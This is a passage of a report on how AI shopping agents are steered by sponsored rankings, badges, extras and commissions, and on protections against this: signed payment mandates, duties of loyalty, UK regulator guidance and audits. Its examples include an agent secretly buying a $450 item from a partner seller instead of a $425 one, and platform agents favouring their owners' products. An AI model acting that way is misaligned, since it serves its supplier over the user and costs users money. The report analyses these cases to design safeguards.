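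That evening the user finds the $800 laptop and disputes the charge. The first version of AP2 includes a guide to the evidence in such disputes. The guide covers two kinds of "mispick". If the agent chose blue shoes instead of red and the user approved the cart, the signed cart shows that the user accepted the mistake. If the agent bought something outside the user's instructions while the user was away, comparing the Intent Mandate with the order shows the discrepancy.

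The laptop purchase fits neither description, because it meets every condition the user signed. The mandate proves that the user authorized a purchase like this one, which helps the merchant, but it has no record of the cheaper laptop. If the user had been present and approved the $990 cart, the merchant's evidence would be even stronger. The guide isn't binding, since each payment network sets its own liability rules, and version 0.2 leaves dispute handling to others.

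Mandates stop some bad purchases. A $1,050 laptop would fail the check. If the mandate allowed only a laptop, a $99.99 subscription added to the basket would fail too. But a preselected $9 charge for express delivery would pass, because it would bring the total to only $999.

A merchant also has some freedom within the user's conditions. In one AP2 example, a user wants two concert tickets close to the stage for up to $1,000, and three kinds of seats qualify. The merchant decides whether to ask the user to choose or to supply the cheapest seats, and the example contains no rule against supplying the most expensive ones.

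The first version also shares the Intent Mandate with the merchant, who may then learn the user's budget. In another example, a user offers up to 20% extra for a jacket in an out-of-stock color, and the merchant's agent replies with a higher price. This could help a user who really wants the jacket, but a merchant who knows the most a customer will pay has less reason to offer a bargain. Version 0.2 tells agents to reveal only the conditions needed for each check, though whoever checks a price limit still has to see it.

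### Adding a comparative condition

Version 0.2 lets developers add new kinds of conditions if they specify a unique name, a data format and an evaluation procedure for each. For example, a condition could cap the total price at 5% above that of the cheapest equivalent product. If an equivalent laptop costs $800, the cap is $840, and the $990 laptop order fails.

To apply this condition, someone has to determine which laptops are equivalent. Ordinary code can't judge that two laptops are about equally good, so it would need a list of features to compare, such as processor, memory, weight and warranty. If it required the same model number, a seller could avoid the comparison by giving the laptop a number that no other store uses. If it compared only memory and processor, it might reject a $990 laptop whose battery made it worth the price.

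The verifier also needs a complete list of offers, with delivery charges, taxes and stock levels at the time of purchase. A single merchant has data only on its own stock, and a marketplace has data on what all its sellers charge there but not on what they charge on other sites.

AP2 makes the merchant responsible for checking the order, but in this case the merchant would profit from reporting that no cheaper equivalent existed. A signed list of offers could still be incomplete, because the signature proves only who supplied it. An independent price-comparison service could do the check if marketplaces gave it their full catalogs. Marketplaces could also deposit dated copies of their catalogs with an auditor, who could look for missing offers after a dispute. The verification tool built for CAVEAT makes a similar check inside one store, but apparently nobody has tested a payment mandate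 with a comparative condition.

### Platform agents and agent advocates

Better records don't help the user much if the agent is working for someone else. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes "platform agents", which serve the interests of the company that controls them, from "agent advocates", which represent only the user. Most real agents would fall between the two.

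Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to dominate by default. Large platforms already have the users, the data to improve their agents and the money to buy competitors. As people delegate more, they do less of their own research, which makes it easier for a platform to favor its own products or those of paying partners. An agent that has learned a user's habits over several years is also hard to leave, because a new one would have to learn them from scratch.

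Kapoor and colleagues want governments to help make advocates viable by supporting capable open models and affordable computing power, so that small companies don't have to rely on a platform's technology. They also want common technical standards, and competition rules that could stop platforms from blocking agents. Such rules would go further than the decision in Amazon's case against Perplexity, which left Amazon free to block agents by technical means.

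An advocate would have no reason to prefer the $990 laptop but might still buy it. The agents in CAVEAT had no conflict of interest, yet they mostly bought promoted products when steering was on. A loyal agent will still shop poorly if it searches badly. This is a particular problem for advocates that run on a user's own computer, since even the small model trained for CAVEAT failed most of its tasks.

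### What a duty of loyalty would forbid

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and $425 but buys at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller, and the user never learns about the lower price. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty under agency law, which governs people who act for others.

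In the laptop example, the seller paid the store and the agent's supplier received nothing, so the supplier wouldn't have breached a duty of loyalty, even though the user lost more money. The supplier would have breached that duty if it had set up its agent to prefer the $990 laptop because it earned a commission on that laptop.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that the companies that develop and run agents should owe this duty. The software can't owe it, because it isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Under their proposal, these companies would have to:

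- disclose referral fees and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions
- prevent the agent from steering users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests
- use the data collected during a task only for that task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions

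Genasci Smith and colleagues consider disclosure useful but not enough, because a user may never see the options the agent rejected. They doubt that courts would impose the full duty under existing US law, which treats software as a tool of the person using it, so Congress would have to act. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers to register with the FTC and prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense. As of August, it was still a discussion draft.

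Even if Congress adopted the Stanford proposal, it might not cover the laptop buyer at first, because Genasci Smith and colleagues want to start with fields such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe duties of this kind. The word "materially" also leaves room to dispute small losses. A supplier could say that $190 on one laptop is minor, although the same practice across a million purchases would cost users $190 million.

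Consumer groups are trying to make progress without new legislation. In the *Loyal Agents* project, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit known for its product tests, are researching and building prototypes of agents that serve consumers. In *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, Greenwood, a legal technologist at Stanford, illustrates the goal with the example of Bob, who needs a dishwasher. A loyal agent would compare dishwashers by Bob's criteria, so he wouldn't have to sort through sponsored content.

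Consumer Reports also plans to test benchmarks that measure loyalty. For the same project, *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) presents an evaluation framework based on "observable contractual loyalty". Contracts are a practical starting point because a supplier can already promise loyalty in its terms, and a tester can compare the agent's behavior with that promise.

Another approach relies on market pressure. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a meeting on how to reward companies whose agents are truly loyal. The meeting drew on the GliaNet Alliance's pledge for companies. A pledge binds only the companies that sign it, and those that earn money from steering have the least reason to sign.

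A matched control could distinguish disloyalty from poor shopping. A tester would give the agent the same two laptops twice, once with a commission for the agent's supplier on the $990 model and once without. If the agent chose the $990 laptop only when there was a commission, the commission would be the cause. If it chose that laptop both times, the tester would have found poor shopping but no evidence of disloyalty.

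### Cost, vague requests and honest mistakes

For an agent to be neutral, its supplier's income can't depend on what it recommends. A subscription best meets this condition. The user in the laptop example would recover the cost of a year's subscription at $10 a month with that one purchase, but someone who mostly buys groceries might never recover it. Commission makes the agent free to use but brings back the conflict of interest. Even a uniform 2% from every seller would pay the supplier $19.80 for the $990 laptop and $16 for the $800 one. A fixed fee per order would remove that difference, though the supplier would still earn more if users bought more often.

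Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a company could launch a loyal agent and later change its business model. They also expect it will be some time before the most capable agents run on users' own devices, which is partly why they want public support for computing power. That support would lower the price of a neutral agent, but taxpayers would bear some of the cost, including those who don't use one.

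When a request is vague, a regulator would have trouble proving disloyalty from the purchase alone. Bob asks for the best dishwasher for his "needs and budget", and two honest agents could reasonably disagree about whether a quieter machine is worth another $150. The regulator could more easily establish whether a payment affected the choice than whether the choice was the best one, and the matched control can test for this effect even when the request is vague.

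The law also distinguishes loyalty from competence. An agent misled by a sponsored placement has made a mistake but has not been disloyal, and a supplier that had to cover every such loss would pass the cost on to customers. If one purchase in ten went wrong and the average loss was $50, full compensation would add $5 to the cost of each purchase. Suppliers might also limit what their agents can buy, but they would have less reason to fix mistakes if they never had to pay for them.

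A sensible compromise would be to hold suppliers to a standard of reasonable care. A supplier that had tested its agent against common forms of steering and fixed the obvious weaknesses would not be liable for an occasional bad purchase. A supplier would be liable if it knew its agent usually bought the first sponsored listing and advertised the agent as a bargain hunter anyway.

### Who answers for an agent's purchases

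According to the UK CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. The CMA can fine a business that breaks consumer law up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers.

One of the CMA's examples is a service whose agent finds customers the cheapest deals. The service should disclose how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. If such a service's agent recommended the $990 laptop, the company might have to explain why the agent missed the one for $800. The case against the company would be much stronger if it had secretly taken a commission.

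The CMA's research on agents describes steering that harms consumers' economic interests as likely to be unlawful. *Agentic AI and consumers* includes an illustrative case of a business that offers a personal shopping and finance agent. The suggested safeguards include audit logs and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions. But the agent that bought the $990 laptop stayed within its instructions, so that liability rule wouldn't cover the loss.

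When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on November 24, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must design agents around customers' interests and that their terms should not surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had already changed its terms to make them fairer after discussions with the CMA. The CMA will keep reviewing how Muse works in practice, so its statement isn't an approval of the product.

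The UK regulators for financial services, data protection and communications are working with the CMA through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing rules apply to personal agents. In November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what it expects from companies that launch these agents.

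None of this determines whether a user can cancel a purchase because the agent chose badly. But British shoppers can return many online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The user could return the $990 laptop and buy the other one, but would first need to know that the other one existed.

US law is less settled. The FTC's guidelines call for companies to disclose connections that could affect the credibility of an endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the FTC's AI cases from 2024 mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, and that it is unclear which agent practices the FTC would consider unfair.

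### Public profiles of purchasing biases

A user who never sees the $800 laptop can't complain about it, so someone else has to look for such cases. Allouah and colleagues, who built the ACES mock store, suggest publishing a profile of each model's purchasing biases, which could show how much a top position, an ad label or a platform's badge changes the model's choices. Users could then compare agents, and developers would know what to fix.

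Sellers and platforms could use the same profile to learn which badge works best on which agent. Auditors could reduce this risk by giving developers the details first and publishing only an overall score until the developers have had time to respond. Large platforms can run their own tests anyway, so secrecy would mainly disadvantage users and small sellers.

Profiles also go out of date quickly. In ACES, Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices shifted when Google released the final version, and shifted again later even though the model's name stayed the same. A useful profile would need a test date and the exact model version, and auditors would have to repeat the test regularly, even when a supplier hadn't announced an update.

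Small repeat tests can detect large changes in an agent's choices. If an agent chooses a product in about 25% of runs, testing it 50 times before and 50 times after a possible update gives a margin of error of about 17 percentage points for the change, enough to detect a 25-point drop. With 1,000 runs each time, the margin is about 4 points. An auditor could run the small test every week and the large one only when something seemed to have changed.

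Academic researchers do most of this testing, and they usually move on after publishing a paper. Consumer Reports' planned benchmarks could provide more regular testing. Apparently no organization publishes continuously updated profiles of the agents people use.

### Test purchases and access to data

To learn what a real platform does, an auditor needs to have an agent make test purchases on the live site, not in a mock store, and record every page the agent sees. The auditor could send two visitors with the same request, one that identified itself as an agent and one in an ordinary browser, and compare the listings and prices they were shown. An exhaustive search of the store would then show whether either visitor had missed a better offer.

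An outside auditor can't switch off a platform's ads or its ranking formula, so it can rarely compare otherwise identical test purchases made with and without them. It can find that the agent overpaid by $190, but often can't tell why. A platform that recognized the auditor could also treat it better than ordinary customers. eBay's terms prohibit buying agents without its consent, so an independent tester would need either eBay's permission or a legal exemption.

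Regulators with access to internal data could answer more of these questions. They could rerun a month of searches with the payments from sellers set to zero and count how many shoppers would have seen the $800 laptop first. They could also check message records for selective delays like those possible in Magentic Marketplace.

Kapoor and colleagues mention the EU's Digital Services Act as a model for outside audits of platforms, but they think the US is unlikely to adopt similar rules soon. The act requires very large platforms, including Amazon and Booking.com, to undergo an independent audit every year and lets regulators demand data. These audits check whether a platform follows the law and don't measure how well an agent shops there.

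Genasci Smith and colleagues would instead require companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including cases where an agent books an expensive hotel from a commercial partner. This could work for errors that users notice, such as deleted emails. A company is less likely to report steering that it profits from, and it may not know about steering by a store. The UK regulators have opened a form where users can describe their experiences with agents, but users can report only what they notice.

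Better logs would help with all three protections. Besides the purchase, an agent could record the products it inspected, their full prices and any labels or commissions it knew about. In the laptop example, this log would show that the agent never went beyond the first page. The user would have some evidence that the search was careless, and an auditor could look for the same pattern in other purchases. Such detailed records also create a privacy risk, so users should be able to decide who sees them.

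The table compares the protections for each lever. "Tested" means researchers have measured the effect on agents, mostly in simulations, not that publishing the results has protected anyone. "Argued" means there is a reasoned case for the protection but no one has tested it against that lever. "Missing" means the protection doesn't address the lever.

| Steering lever | Signed mandates | Loyalty and agent advocates | Audits |
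|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and sponsored placement | Missing without a comparative condition | Argued, where the agent's supplier profits | Tested |
| Endorsement badges | Missing | Argued, where the agent's supplier profits | Tested |
| Prices that appear late | Argued, through a limit on the total | Missing | Tested |
| Preselected extras | Argued, through a list of permitted items | Missing | Tested |
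| Order in which offers arrive | Missing | Missing | Tested |
| Commissions paid to the agent's supplier | Missing | Argued | Tested |
| Pay and reputation rules for agents that work | Missing | Missing | Tested |
| Refusing entry to agents | Missing | Argued, through competition rules | Missing |
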